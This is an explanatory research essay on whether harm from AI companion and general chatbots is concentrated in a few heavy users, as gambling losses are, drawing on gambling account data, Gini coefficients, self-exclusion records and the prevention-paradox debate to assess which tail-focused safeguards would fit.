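# Whether harm from AI chatbots is concentrated in a few heavy users, as losses are in gambling, and which gambling safeguards would then fit

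## What does it mean for harm to be concentrated in a few heavy users?

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most people use general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, for information, writing and other tasks, but some also use them for comfort or company. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell a simulated friend or partner. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults used them for companionship.

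Some of these users may be harmed, and anyone who wants to prevent that has to decide whom to protect. Gambling offers a model, since a small share of players loses most of the money. *Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers* (Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) cites a figure for poker in which 1% of players supplied 60% of the operators' revenue. Several gambling safeguards are aimed at such players. Operators cap players' losses, compute early-warning flags (automatic signals, based on a player's behaviour, that the player may be at risk), and contact players they are worried about. Players can also ask for self-exclusion, which locks them out for a set time.

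A tail-focused safeguard acts only or mainly on heavy or flagged users, so it can leave everyone else undisturbed. This approach could also work for chatbots if a few users bear most of the harm. If the harm is instead spread over many ordinary users, a pattern public health researchers call the prevention paradox, protecting the heaviest users misses most of it. Reducing that harm would take a universal safeguard, such as a change to how the chatbot replies to everyone.

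Researchers on both gambling and chatbots have favoured studying a small group of users. Fiedler and colleagues read the earlier gambling literature as evidence that spending and gambling problems are concentrated in the same small group, and concluded that research should not focus on average gamblers. They added, though, that nobody knew how far the heaviest spenders and the people with gambling problems overlap. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, and urged others to study those users. Phang and colleagues work at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Their evidence is mostly about use, so it does not by itself show that harm is concentrated too.

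### Measuring concentration

Suppose that in one month six gamblers lose £1 each, two lose £2 each, one loses £10 and one loses £80, for a total of £100. The tail is the small share of people with the highest losses, here the player who lost £80 or, on a looser definition, the top two. A top share is the part of the total that comes from a given top percentage of people. The top 10% (one person) account for 80% of the losses and the top 20% for 90%. The average loss is £10, but only one of the ten gamblers lost that amount.

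The Gini coefficient puts the whole distribution into one number, from 0 when everyone loses the same to nearly 1 when one person loses everything. To compute it, line the gamblers up from smallest loss to largest and add up the losses along the line. The first six account for 6% of the total, the first eight for 10%, the first nine for 20%, and all ten for 100%. Plotted against the share of gamblers counted so far, these figures form the Lorenz curve, L(z), and the coefficient is

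G = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ L(z) dz,

that is, one minus twice the area under the curve. With straight lines between the points, the area here is 0.109, so G is 0.78. The highest value ten people could reach is 0.9, because even a player who lost the entire £100 would still be a tenth of the group. Among millions of players the ceiling is almost exactly 1.

Both measures depend on who is in the group. If we add ten people who hold accounts but did not bet that month, the top 10% becomes two people with 90% of the losses and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.89, even though nobody has lost more money. Results for chatbots differ in the same way when one researcher counts every account holder and another counts only those who use the chatbot for emotional support.

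### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Harm is concentrated in a few heavy users" combines three claims: a few people account for most of the use, a few people bear most of the harm, and we can tell who is harmed from how much they use chatbots. A safeguard triggered by heavy use depends on all three being true.

Suppose the ten gamblers are instead chatbot users, A to J, and the pounds are hours of conversation in a month. Suppose also, unrealistically, that harm can be measured in points and that the group suffers 100 of them. The table shows three ways the points might be distributed.

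| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
| Harm in proportion to use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
| Harm spread evenly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm to one light user | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Use is equally concentrated in all three cases. If harm is proportional to use, limiting the hours of J, the heaviest of the ten users, addresses most of it. If harm is spread evenly, J bears only a tenth of it, so the same limit achieves little. In the third case, all the harm falls on C, a light user who perhaps opened the chatbot once, in a crisis, and got a dangerous answer. Harm is then more concentrated than use (the Gini coefficient is 0.9), but ranking users by hours would still make C a low priority.

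The dose-response curve relates the amount of exposure to the size of its effect. Harm can keep rising with use and still be fairly spread out across users. If harm grew with the square root of hours, J would suffer about nine times as much as A, but J's share of the total would be only 43%, and the eight lightest users would together bear almost as much as J. So a study could find that heavier users do worse even if much or most of the harm falls outside the heaviest few.

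Even when every harmed person is a heavy user, screening for heavy use may mostly flag people who are unharmed. If ten of 1,000 users come to serious harm, and all ten are among the heaviest 100, flagging those 100 catches all ten but also 90 people who are fine. The base rate of serious harm is 1% overall and still only 10% among the heaviest 100. Whether the 90 false alarms matter depends on what the flag triggers. A friendly message barely inconveniences those users, but a lockout could take away something they value.

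Nguyen and colleagues measured emotional reliance and harm separately in real conversations. After excluding pure role-play, they read 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They marked behaviour suggesting that the person relied on the AI emotionally, such as deferring to its judgement about a relationship, and signs that the exchange had left the person worse off. Reliance behaviour appeared in 72 histories (63.2%) and signs of harm in 12 (10.5%). Five histories contained 60.7% of all the user messages marked for reliance.

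The harms to the 12 users ranged from serious dependency to passing irritation. One user treated her chatbot as a romantic partner and felt guilty about not giving it more time. Another talked briefly with a chatbot as a possible friend, disliked its humour and turned it down. The count includes only what users wrote to the chatbot, so it would miss a lost job or friendship that they never mentioned. The lists of reliance behaviours and harms also overlap, because emotional dependence on the AI is counted as a reliance behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. This may make reliance and harm look more closely linked than they are.

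### What counts as harm from gambling

*Understanding gambling related harm* (Langham, Thorne and colleagues, 2016) defines harm as any adverse consequence that gambling starts or makes worse and that reduces the health or wellbeing of a person, a family or a community. The definition is based on earlier literature, interviews and focus groups with 35 professionals, interviews with 25 people who had experienced harm, and 469 posts on gambling help forums. Harm in this sense is an outcome that may result from behaviour such as losing control of one's betting, and it can affect people who have never placed a bet. A 2024 scoping review, *Towards a conceptual framework for the prevention of gambling-related harms*, groups the outcomes under resources, relationships and health, which together include debt, damaged marriages, distress and suicide.

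The 2025 round of the *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, run for the national regulator, the Gambling Commission, has figures for many of these harms. Among people who had gambled in the past year, 2.7% reported at least one severe consequence, most often the breakdown of a relationship (1.7%). Milder consequences were more common: 6.4% had cut spending on everyday items at least occasionally and 5.8% had used savings or borrowed. Of all participants, 11.3% had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year, and 4.6% of those said this was related to their gambling. The Commission considers the suicide data too uncertain for a national estimate. Of people close to someone who gambles, 4.8% had suffered a severe consequence from that person's gambling.

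Problem gambling is a narrower idea. It means gambling with serious loss of control and damage to the person's life. Researchers often measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions about behaviour and consequences, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. In the 2025 survey, 2.4% of adults scored 8 or more, about 1.3 million people. Estimates vary a good deal with the survey method. SBC News (2026) reported that the rate was about 1% in 2024 in the Health Survey for England, against 2.7% in the Commission's survey published the previous October. The Commission attributes much of such gaps to people admitting less when an interviewer is present.

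The PGSI does not measure how much someone gambles. The Gambling Commission's *Measuring the adverse consequences from gambling* explains that a person can gamble heavily and score 0, or score 8 or more at any level of involvement, though it is likely to be heavy. The PGSI is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it combines symptoms and consequences into a single score and largely leaves out the gambler's family and friends. Finding that heavy spenders score high on it is therefore some evidence of harm, but weaker evidence than a direct count of debts or separations would be.

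Harm minimisation usually means reducing the damage from an activity without banning it. Langham and colleagues point out that the term is ambiguous until someone defines the harm. A limit that saves a hundred thousand people a few pounds each and a phone call that keeps one person from bankruptcy are both harm minimisation. A regulator cannot say which did more until it decides what to count as harm.

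### What counts as harm from chatbots

Phang and colleagues use the term "affective use" for turning to a chatbot out of emotional need (to find empathy, manage a mood or express feelings) rather than to get information or finish a task. Affective use is not itself a harm, and it can help, as when someone talks through a bad day and then sleeps better.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by a large expert group, discusses several proposed harms, including emotional dependence, increased loneliness, the encouragement of delusional thinking, and psychosis or suicide among people who had been using a chatbot. It also describes people's judgement weakening when they rely on AI to think for them, though some of the evidence comes from AI tools other than chatbots. The report finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular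 mental illness. Vulnerable people may simply use chatbots more, and chatbots may also worsen existing conditions.

Researchers have used questionnaires to measure two of these notions, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence is a felt need for the chatbot that causes distress or displaces other relationships. Phang and colleagues measured it with a scale on affective dependence whose criteria include intense longing for a partner. Problematic use means addiction-like signs such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control, which they measured with a scale written for ChatGPT. Terms borrowed from gambling may imply more than the evidence supports. Psychiatry recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, but *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that did not establish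 either true attachment to chatbots and robots or a distinct addiction to them. The reviewers described involvement as a wide spectrum. Some people will score high on a questionnaire modelled on addiction whether or not such a disorder exists, so high scores alone do not establish one.

According to OpenAI figures cited by Bengio and colleagues, about 0.15% of people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, and about 0.07%, or some 490,000 people at the time, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. These percentages show that few users have such signs, but not that harm is concentrated in heavy users. Those who show the signs could be the heaviest users, the lightest or a cross-section of everyone, and some were surely unwell before they started using ChatGPT.

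### Chatbots have no equivalent of money lost

The biggest difference between gambling and chatbot use is that gambling has a natural unit, money lost, which measures use and is also part of the harm. Losses can be added up across different games and over weeks. Because players' losses are the operator's earnings, an online operator already has the figure for every customer. But losing £80 means little to one person and a missed electricity bill to another, and Langham and colleagues object that spending data are usually too aggregated to compare with a person's income. For many players, the loss is also the price of an evening they enjoyed. Still, ranking gamblers by losses gives some indication of who is being harmed.

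No single measure of chatbot use captures both use and harm, as money lost does in gambling. Payment is a poor guide because many people use chatbots free or for a flat monthly fee. Message counts are hard to compare between text and voice, because someone typing may put five questions into one message while someone speaking asks them one at a time. Phang and colleagues therefore ranked the participants in their 28-day trial by time spent. In their study of the live platform, they identified "power users" by the number of voice messages sent in a day, and measured affective use by the share of a person's conversations in which an automatic classifier found emotional content. Each measure was sensible for its purpose, but they may identify different people as the heaviest users. An office worker who drafts documents with ChatGPT for six hours a day is near the top by time and near the bottom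 by emotional content, and the reverse is true of someone who writes to it about a divorce for ten minutes each night.

None of these units measures loss, either. An hour with a chatbot may replace time with friends, or it may comfort somebody who has none. Nguyen and colleagues contrast emotional support with decision-making, where there is a fairly clear line because a person has relied too much on AI if they accepted a wrong output. Drawing a line for emotional support by intensity alone would require deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much. They look instead for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy, which measures of usage don't record.

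A gambling researcher can start from the operator's accounts, but a chatbot researcher has to measure use and harm separately, then match them for each person. Phang and colleagues did this in their trial, matching each participant's time using the chatbot to their questionnaire answers on loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished.

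## How much of gambling losses comes from a small share of players?

According to online operators' records, the top fifth of customers in British Columbia and in Great Britain accounted for about 90% of a year's losses. In Norway, where a state monopoly caps what anyone can lose, the top tenth accounted for about half. These figures depend a good deal on how researchers treat players who win, how long they follow people and whom they count as a customer.

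### What operators' records show

Some of the most extreme figures come from bwin, a European gambling site. In *Does Pareto Rule Internet Gambling?*, Tom, LaPlante and Shaffer (2014) used twelve months of betting records from 1,384 bwin customers to calculate the smallest share who accounted for 80% of the total. According to Fiedler and colleagues, this share was 4.9% for losses at online casino games and 5.7% for revenue from fixed-odds sports betting, though two later papers give 7% for sports betting. Even if all 1,384 customers had played casino games, 4.9% of them would be only 68 people. The customers had also volunteered to fill in a questionnaire about gambling problems, and volunteers may not gamble like other customers.

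*Pareto Distributions in Online Casino Gambling* (Deng, Lesch and Clark, 2021) used records from British Columbia's lottery corporation covering all 30,902 people who placed at least one bet in its online casino between October 2014 and September 2015. These customers lost about C$55 million in total. The average loss was C$1,786, but the median was C$99. The top 20% of customers accounted for 90% of net losses (stakes minus winnings), and the top 1% for 30%.

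*Patterns of Play Technical Report 2* (Forrest and McHale, 2022) uses records from July 2018 to June 2019 for 139,152 British accounts at seven gambling firms. The researchers deliberately selected many frequent gamblers, then weighted the results to represent all 10.2 million accounts active at those firms. About 81% of accounts either won money or lost less than £200 over the year, while 3.1% lost more than £2,000. The results describe betting better than "gaming" (slots, casino games and bingo), because the seven firms took 85.5% of British online betting revenue but only 37.5% of gaming revenue.

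Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, later ranked the same accounts by the amount staked. The top 1% supplied 37% of revenue and the top 20% supplied 89%. But an account needed only £1,389 in stakes over the year to be in the top 20%, and some people near that threshold lost only about £100. The top 1% each staked more than £70,000, and a typical loss in that group was a few thousand pounds. Concentration may have fallen since 2019. Forrest and McHale cite a Gambling Commission statement that one major operator had cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years, although the Commission did not define high spending.

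Losses in Norway were much less concentrated. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (2024) uses a random sample of 39,995 people who gambled with the state-owned monopoly, Norsk Tipping, in 2019. Across its 14 games, the top 1% accounted for 18% of losses, and the Gini coefficient was 0.65. Norsk Tipping stops customers from losing more than 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month, and the researchers think losses would be more concentrated without such limits. That seems likely, but lotteries may also help explain the low concentration, since most of the sample played them and lottery spending is fairly even in other countries too. The data also leave out foreign sites, where some of the heaviest losses may have occurred. The researchers cite an estimate that the 2.1% of people with gambling problems accounted for 17% of turnover on legal gambling in Norway and 46% of turnover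 at foreign operators.

| | Customers ranked by | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, online casino (Deng and colleagues) | net loss | 30% | – | – | 90% |
| Great Britain, seven online operators (Forrest and McHale) | amount staked | 37% | 67% | 79% | 89% |
| Norway, state monopoly (*Concentration of gambling spending by product type*) | net loss | 18% | 40% | 52% | – |

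### Players who win

The British researchers ranked people by stakes because some gamblers finish the year ahead. About 10% of the British Columbia customers and 23% of the British betting accounts did. The operator pays these winners out of what the others lose, so the customers who lose most can together lose more than its net takings. The top fifth of customers in British Columbia lost 103% of the casino's net takings in October 2014 and 98.7% over the full year. Deng and colleagues calculated their 90% figure by counting each winner's losses as zero.

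Forrest and McHale object that ranking players by their losses discards information. Someone who gambles heavily all year and then wins a jackpot drops to the bottom of the ranking, even though the same habits may make them one of the biggest losers next year. Ranking by stakes avoids this problem, but some of the people who stake the most lose almost nothing. In Britain, an estimated 815 accounts placed 10% of all the money bet. The largest of these accounts, which together placed 1% of the money, yielded only 0.01% of betting revenue, probably because their owners were skilled. The top 1% of bettors placed 52.5% of stakes but supplied 36.4% of revenue.

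The treatment of winners may also help explain why two studies of bwin's casino disagree widely. Tom and colleagues found that 4.9% of casino customers made 80% of the losses. An earlier study followed new casino customers for two years and ranked them by the amount they staked. The top 5% supplied 49.4% of the casino's winnings, according to calculations from its tables by Forrest and McHale, who also find it unclear how Tom and colleagues treated winners. The 4.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to online casinos in general.

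### How long to watch, and whom to count

In British Columbia, the top fifth of players accounted for about 81% of losses in any single month but 90% over the year. The share can rise over a longer period even if nobody gambles differently. Suppose a casino has ten customers each month. Two regulars lose £40 each and the other eight lose £2.50 each, so the top 20% (the two regulars) account for £80 of the £100 lost. If the regulars return every month but the other eight are always new, the casino has 50 customers over six months, and they lose £600 in total. The top 20% is now ten people, the two regulars and eight of the others, who together lost £500, or 83%.

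Deng and colleagues found that about 80% of the first month's top fifth were still gambling on the site a year later, against about 60% of the rest, and that new customers kept arriving. Among only the people who had gambled in the first month, the top fifth's share stayed at about 81% however long the period. The researchers recommend using a full year, since the share among all customers had nearly levelled off by then.

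Counting inactive accounts also raises the top share, as in the example of the ten gamblers. The three large studies count only people who gambled at least once in the year, but many of them barely gambled. More than a fifth of British betting accounts placed bets on only one day, and 5.3% bet only on the day of the Grand National, a famous horse race. If we dropped the half of British accounts with the lowest stakes, which contribute almost nothing, the share of the top 20% would fall from 89% to about 80%.

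Account data can also count one person as several. A gambler who loses £20 with each of four operators looks like four gamblers who lost £20 each. Forrest and McHale had a month of data from thirteen operators for *Analysis of Play Among British Online Gamblers*, and had to treat each operator's customers as separate individuals. Heavy spenders seem especially likely to be counted more than once. Hing, Russell and colleagues (2022) surveyed 320 regular sports bettors and 402 regular race bettors in Australia every day or two for three weeks, and those who spent more held more accounts.

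A follow-up survey to Patterns of Play found the same, and half of the higher spenders with other accounts said the account in the study made up half or less of their online gambling. Forrest and McHale therefore treat their counts of people with large losses as minimums. The effect on top shares is harder to predict. Splitting a heavy gambler's losses across accounts makes losses look more evenly spread, but a second account that is hardly used counts as another light customer and raises the top share.

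### What surveys and bank records add

Surveys can cover all of a person's gambling, including cash bets and casino visits. Fiedler and colleagues found Gini coefficients of 0.84 in France, 0.80 in Québec and 0.88 in Germany. The French and Québec data came from telephone surveys, while the German survey also recruited some people at gambling venues and treatment centres. In an online panel of regular British sports bettors, the coefficients were above 0.70 for most activities and highest, at about 0.96, for online casinos and for table games in physical casinos. In a Finnish survey described in the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023), 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending.

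People are bad at remembering how much they have won or lost gambling. Forrest and McHale cite an Australian study that asked 514 customers of a betting site how much they had won or lost on it in the past thirty days and checked their answers against the site's records. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. The surveys also asked different questions. The French one asked how much of their own money people usually spent per session, ignoring winnings, while the German one asked for the total won or lost over a year. Forrest and McHale's own Gini coefficients from account records, 0.87 for betting and 0.88 for gaming, fall inside the range of the three surveys. This agreement only partly supports the survey figures, because the French and Québec surveys largely measured outlay and the account records measured losses.

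Surveys can also make spending look more even than it is, because heavy gamblers may not take part or may understate their losses. Forrest and McHale think paid online panels may instead exaggerate concentration, because such panels seem to attract too few casual players. But leaving out light spenders normally lowers the share of spending that comes from the top few percent of players, as it would with the British accounts, so it is unclear whether these panels overstate or understate concentration.

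Bank records don't rely on gamblers' memories and can combine a person's losses across operators, though they show little about cash gambling. *Gambling among indebted individuals* uses the bank transactions of about 13,000 people in Finland who were in debt and had gambled in the past year. The top 5% accounted for 54% of the losses, losing an average of €77,422 each. Because everyone in the sample was already in debt, we can't infer from this how concentrated losses are among gamblers in general.

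### Does high concentration mark an addictive product?

Fiedler and colleagues proposed that regulators use the Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration, as a warning sign that a product is addictive. They reasoned that an addictive product should have many light users and a few very heavy ones, and that operators can compute concentration from their accounts without knowing who has a gambling problem. Gambling tends to be more concentrated than other businesses. The top 20% of customers supplied about 90% of revenue in the British and Canadian gambling data, compared with an average of 67% of turnover across 339 American companies. The figure for a lottery, usually considered one of the less harmful forms of gambling, was 65%.

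Alcohol fits this pattern less well. Although it is addictive, the heaviest fifth of Canadian drinkers accounted for only 72% of consumption. Fiedler and colleagues argue that this is because the body limits how much anyone can drink, whereas nothing physical stops a gambler from placing another bet. They may be right, but then a product could still be addictive even if its heaviest users account for only a modest share of consumption.

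Their test gave mixed results. They compared twelve combinations of game and place, seven from France and five from Québec. Games with a higher Gini coefficient did not have a higher proportion of players with gambling problems. The coefficient did correlate with problem gamblers' share of revenue (r = 0.73) and with the gap between that share and their share of players (r = 0.71). Neither correlation was statistically significant in France or Québec alone. Part of the relationship is also mathematical, because a small group that spends far more than everyone else raises the Gini coefficient whether its members are addicted or rich.

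The British data show another difficulty. The table ranks customers of each product by the amount they staked on it.

| Product | Revenue from top 1% | Revenue from top 20% | Yearly stakes needed to enter top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingo | 34% | 83% | £103 |
| Sports betting | 35% | 88% | £512 |
| Slots | 41% | 90% | £1,741 |
| Live casino | 44% | 92% | £697 |
| Horse and dog racing | 52% | 91% | £293 |
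| Virtual casino | 60% | 94% | £559 |

Top shares and Gini coefficients ignore the amount of money involved. In an example from Forrest and McHale, 1,000 customers each spend £200 a week on a product, and its Gini coefficient is 0, the same as if they each spent £2. Slots players have to stake almost six times as much as race bettors to be in the top fifth of their group, even though betting on races looks riskier by top share.

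Regulation also affects the ranking. In Norway, Keno, a lottery with a daily draw, was among the most concentrated games, while two products resembling slot machines were not. Those two products have some of the tightest restrictions, including mandatory breaks, and the Norwegian researchers suspect that these restrictions reduced the largest losses. A regulator that looked only at concentration could mistake the effect of its own restrictions for evidence that a product was safe.

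Fu's 2024 thesis, *Concentrated behaviour in online gambling*, is the most direct challenge. Fu analysed nearly 5 billion bets made by more than 100,000 customers of the British Columbia online casino between 2013 and 2019. The top fifth of players typically accounted for around 90% of bets and revenue across products, but play was consistently most concentrated in video poker and least concentrated in slots. The top fifth of slots players were two to three times as likely as other slots players to have a record of self-exclusion, while the top fifth of video poker players were only 1 to 1.5 times as likely as other video poker players. Heavy play was therefore most closely tied to this sign of harm in the least concentrated product.

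This is good evidence against ranking products by concentration, although people exclude themselves from gambling as a whole rather than from a particular game. Someone who self-excluded after losing heavily on slots, but had also tried video poker twice, would count as a light video poker player with a self-exclusion record, which would shrink the ratio for video poker. Even so, a regulator who ranked the games' harmfulness by concentration would have put slots last.

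### From losses to self-exclusions

Account records don't show who has a gambling problem, so Tom and colleagues gave bwin customers a short screening questionnaire. Among the customers who produced 80% of the activity, between 38% and 67% screened positive for gambling problems, depending on the measure of activity, compared with 24% to 35% of other customers. But only 2% of the site's subscribers answered the invitation, and people worried about their gambling may have been more likely to reply.

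Deng and colleagues used self-exclusion as a rough proxy for problem gambling because the operator had that record for every customer. In earlier research, about three-quarters of people who excluded themselves showed signs of disordered gambling on a questionnaire, but many problem gamblers never exclude themselves.

In British Columbia, 16.3% of the top fifth by net loss had excluded themselves at some point since opening their account, against 5.9% of the rest. Heavy losers were therefore nearly three times as likely to have done so. But there were four times as many people in the other group:

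- top fifth: 16.3% of 6,180 customers, or 1,007 people
- everyone else: 5.9% of 24,722 customers, or 1,458 people

The 20% of customers with 90% of the losses accounted for 41% of the self-exclusions (1,007 of 2,465). That is about twice their share of customers but less than half their share of losses. Ranked by number of bets instead, the top 20% placed 92% of the bets and accounted for 34% of the self-exclusions.

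The true overlap between heavy gambling and self-exclusion may be larger, because a heavy gambler who had self-excluded for most of the year could not lose much in that time and so might fall into the lower group. The data do not separate these people from those who excluded themselves in an earlier year and came back to gamble lightly. Still, on these figures, a safeguard limited to the top fifth by losses would have missed 1,458 of the 2,465 customers who had self-excluded at some point.

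## Do the heaviest losers also bear most of the harm from gambling?

The heaviest losers probably don't bear most of the harm, if mild harms count as well as grave ones. People with severe gambling problems seem to suffer most of the gravest harms, such as suicide attempts and lost jobs, but other gamblers are so numerous that together they report most of the milder ones. The self-exclusion records from British Columbia suggested the same. Most other studies rank gamblers by symptoms instead of losses, and measure how much of the harm falls on problem gamblers.

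### From heart disease to gambling

The idea that most cases of harm can come from people at low risk was first worked out for heart disease. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) contrasted a high-risk approach, which protects the most susceptible people, such as by treating everyone with high cholesterol, with a population approach, which tries to lower everyone's risk, such as by changing what a whole country eats. *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel and colleagues, 2006) describes how Rose had used blood pressure and cholesterol to show that a small improvement across an entire population reduces deaths more than treating only the people with high levels.

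Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men have high cholesterol, and that 10% of them will have a heart attack, compared with 3% of the other 900. The men with high cholesterol are more than three times as likely to have one, but they account for only 10 of the 37 heart attacks, so preventing all of their heart attacks would still leave 27.

As Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* explains, Rose's paradox is that a policy can greatly benefit a population while offering little to any individual in it. Gambling researchers usually use "prevention paradox" more narrowly, to mean that low-risk gamblers suffer more harm in total than high-risk gamblers do, even though each high-risk gambler suffers more.

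### How much worse off does the tail have to be?

Suppose the tail is a share p of all users, and each member suffers on average r times as much harm as each person outside it. If the average harm outside the tail is one unit, the tail contributes pr units per head of the population and everyone else contributes 1 − p. The tail's share of all harm is therefore

share = pr / (pr + 1 − p).

The tail bears most of the harm only if r exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is a demanding condition when the tail is small.

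| Size of tail (p) | Tail's share of harm if r = 20 | r needed for half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 99 |
| 5% | 51% | 19 |
| 10% | 69% | 9 |
| 20% | 83% | 4 |

In British Columbia, the fifth of customers who lost the most were about 2.8 times as likely as the others to have excluded themselves from gambling. This is a large difference, but they still made up less than half of those who self-excluded, since they would have had to be four times as likely to reach half.

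Researchers can therefore agree that problem gamblers are far worse off than anyone else and still disagree about their share of the harm. One researcher may define the group more narrowly, which lowers p, or give less weight to severe harms, which lowers r. Both choices matter in the dispute over gambling.

### The Victorian estimate

The dispute grew out of Browne, Langham and colleagues' *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (2016), a report on the Australian state. They asked experts, gamblers and members of the public to judge how much different combinations of gambling harms would reduce a person's quality of life. They then multiplied the average reduction for each risk group by the number of people in it. The Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation's *Hidden harm* (2017) gives the best-known result, that low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers account for 85% of the harm.

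We can roughly reproduce this figure from two sets of published numbers. The group sizes below are from the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation's *Low risk and moderate risk gambling* (2017). The weights are those that *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) cites for Victoria. They run from 0, for no loss of health or wellbeing, to 1, for a life not worth living.

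| Risk group (PGSI score) | Adults | Weight | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk (1–2) | 391,188 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Moderate-risk (3–7) | 122,493 | 0.29 | 35% |
| Problem gamblers (8 or more) | 36,000 | 0.44 | 15% |

A weight of 0.13 seems high for the low-risk group, which someone can enter by answering "sometimes" to a single PGSI question. It makes ten years as a low-risk gambler worth 8.7 years in full health, and the foundation compares the harm to living with a moderate anxiety disorder. But even if low-risk gamblers suffered no harm, problem gamblers would still account for only 31% of the total, and moderate-risk gamblers for the rest. Problem gamblers would bear half the harm only if the weights for both milder groups were more than five times too high.

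The scale itself affects the result more. The maximum weight is 1, which represents a life not worth living. Even if every problem gambler had that weight, the group would account for only 29% of the harm. On this scale, eight low-risk gamblers together suffer slightly more than one person whose life is not worth living. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the 85% figure, even if the survey data were corrected.

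### Objections and replies

Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, argued that the evidence was too weak to show that low-risk gamblers bear the greater burden of harm. One concern was that researchers misclassify some people as low-risk. If a problem gambler plays down his symptoms but admits to his debts, researchers count his debts as harm to a low-risk gambler. Another concern was that yes/no scoring counts someone who paid one bill late the same as someone who pays every bill late, which understates the harm to the heavier gambler.

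Delfabbro and King also thought that researchers were confusing behaviour with harm and defining harm too broadly. Returning to win back lost money, for instance, is a warning sign but not necessarily a harm. If the threshold is low enough, almost any gambler can report some harm, and the largest group will report the most in total. They recommended concentrating on harms that materially affect people's quality of life, and doubted that mild and severe states can be compared on one scale.

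Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that the Victorian report had never counted harms in this way. Its raters judged the overall effect on a person's life and could answer "none at all", so a trivial harm could receive no weight. Browne and Rockloff thought this was fairer than letting researchers decide which harms are bad enough to count. They also defended the use of a single scale, arguing that the World Health Organization uses one to compare hundreds of conditions and that rejecting it would mean giving up such estimates for every disease.

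This is a good answer to the charge that the Victorian report treated trivial and grave harms alike, but a weaker one to the worry that raters exaggerated the severity of mild harms. Browne and Rockloff conceded that stigma and the framing of the questions could raise those ratings, and that nobody had yet subtracted the benefits of gambling. They argued that the bias would have to be very large to change their conclusion. The fivefold error calculated above supports them, if one accepts the scale.

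Neither side has fully dealt with causation. Browne and colleagues acknowledge that studies of this kind have not yet separated the effects of gambling from those of conditions that often accompany it, such as alcohol abuse. They also cite an estimate, based on differences in wellbeing scores, that attributes 46.2% of the harm to low-risk gamblers, 38.5% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15.3% to problem gamblers. These shares are close to the Victorian ones, but the calculation treats the whole gap in wellbeing between each group and gamblers without problems as an effect of gambling. Some people in these groups may have gambled because they were already unhappy. Even a small error matters for the low-risk group, because the calculation multiplies it by so many people.

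### Counting harms one at a time

In their reply, Browne and Rockloff suggested a more direct test, which was to check, for each harm, which risk group most of the cases came from. They ran that test in *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (2018). They asked about 72 harms in a survey of 1,524 people who had recently gambled on something other than lotteries, and weighted the answers to match the rates of gambling problems in Victoria. For most of the harms, more cases came from the lower-risk groups combined than from problem gamblers. This was true even of some serious harms, including losing a job, ending a relationship and needing emergency welfare. The exceptions were some of the rare and severe harms.

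This test is partly circular because the PGSI counts consequences as well as symptoms, so people who suffer enough harm tend to be classed as problem gamblers by definition. Browne and Rockloff pointed this out themselves. The circularity probably makes the test less likely to support the prevention paradox, because it moves badly harmed people into the problem gambling group.

Volberg, Zorn and colleagues (2021), in *Gambling Harm and the Prevention Paradox in Massachusetts*, reduced the problem by grouping people only by symptoms of lost control and dependence. They also used a stricter list of 20 harms, covering significant problems such as bankruptcy, domestic violence and job loss, whether suffered by the gambler or by someone close to them. The analysis included 5,481 people who gambled at least monthly.

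The 61 people with five or more symptoms reported an average of 5.3 harms each, against 0.16 for everyone else, which makes r about 33. They accounted for 27% of all the harms reported. Because they were only 1.1% of the sample, r would have had to be about 89 for their share to reach half. The title of UMass Amherst's *Most Gambling Harms in Massachusetts Reported by Low-risk Gamblers* is slightly misleading, because "low-risk" there covers everyone with fewer than five symptoms, including 115 people with three or four.

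The exact share is uncertain. Volberg and colleagues excluded 148 people who reported at least one symptom but skipped other questions, more than twice the number in the top group. They also combined a random sample with an online panel whose members reported specific harms three to four times as often as people in the random sample. They advise against applying the results to the whole state, although both samples ranked the types of harm in a similar order.

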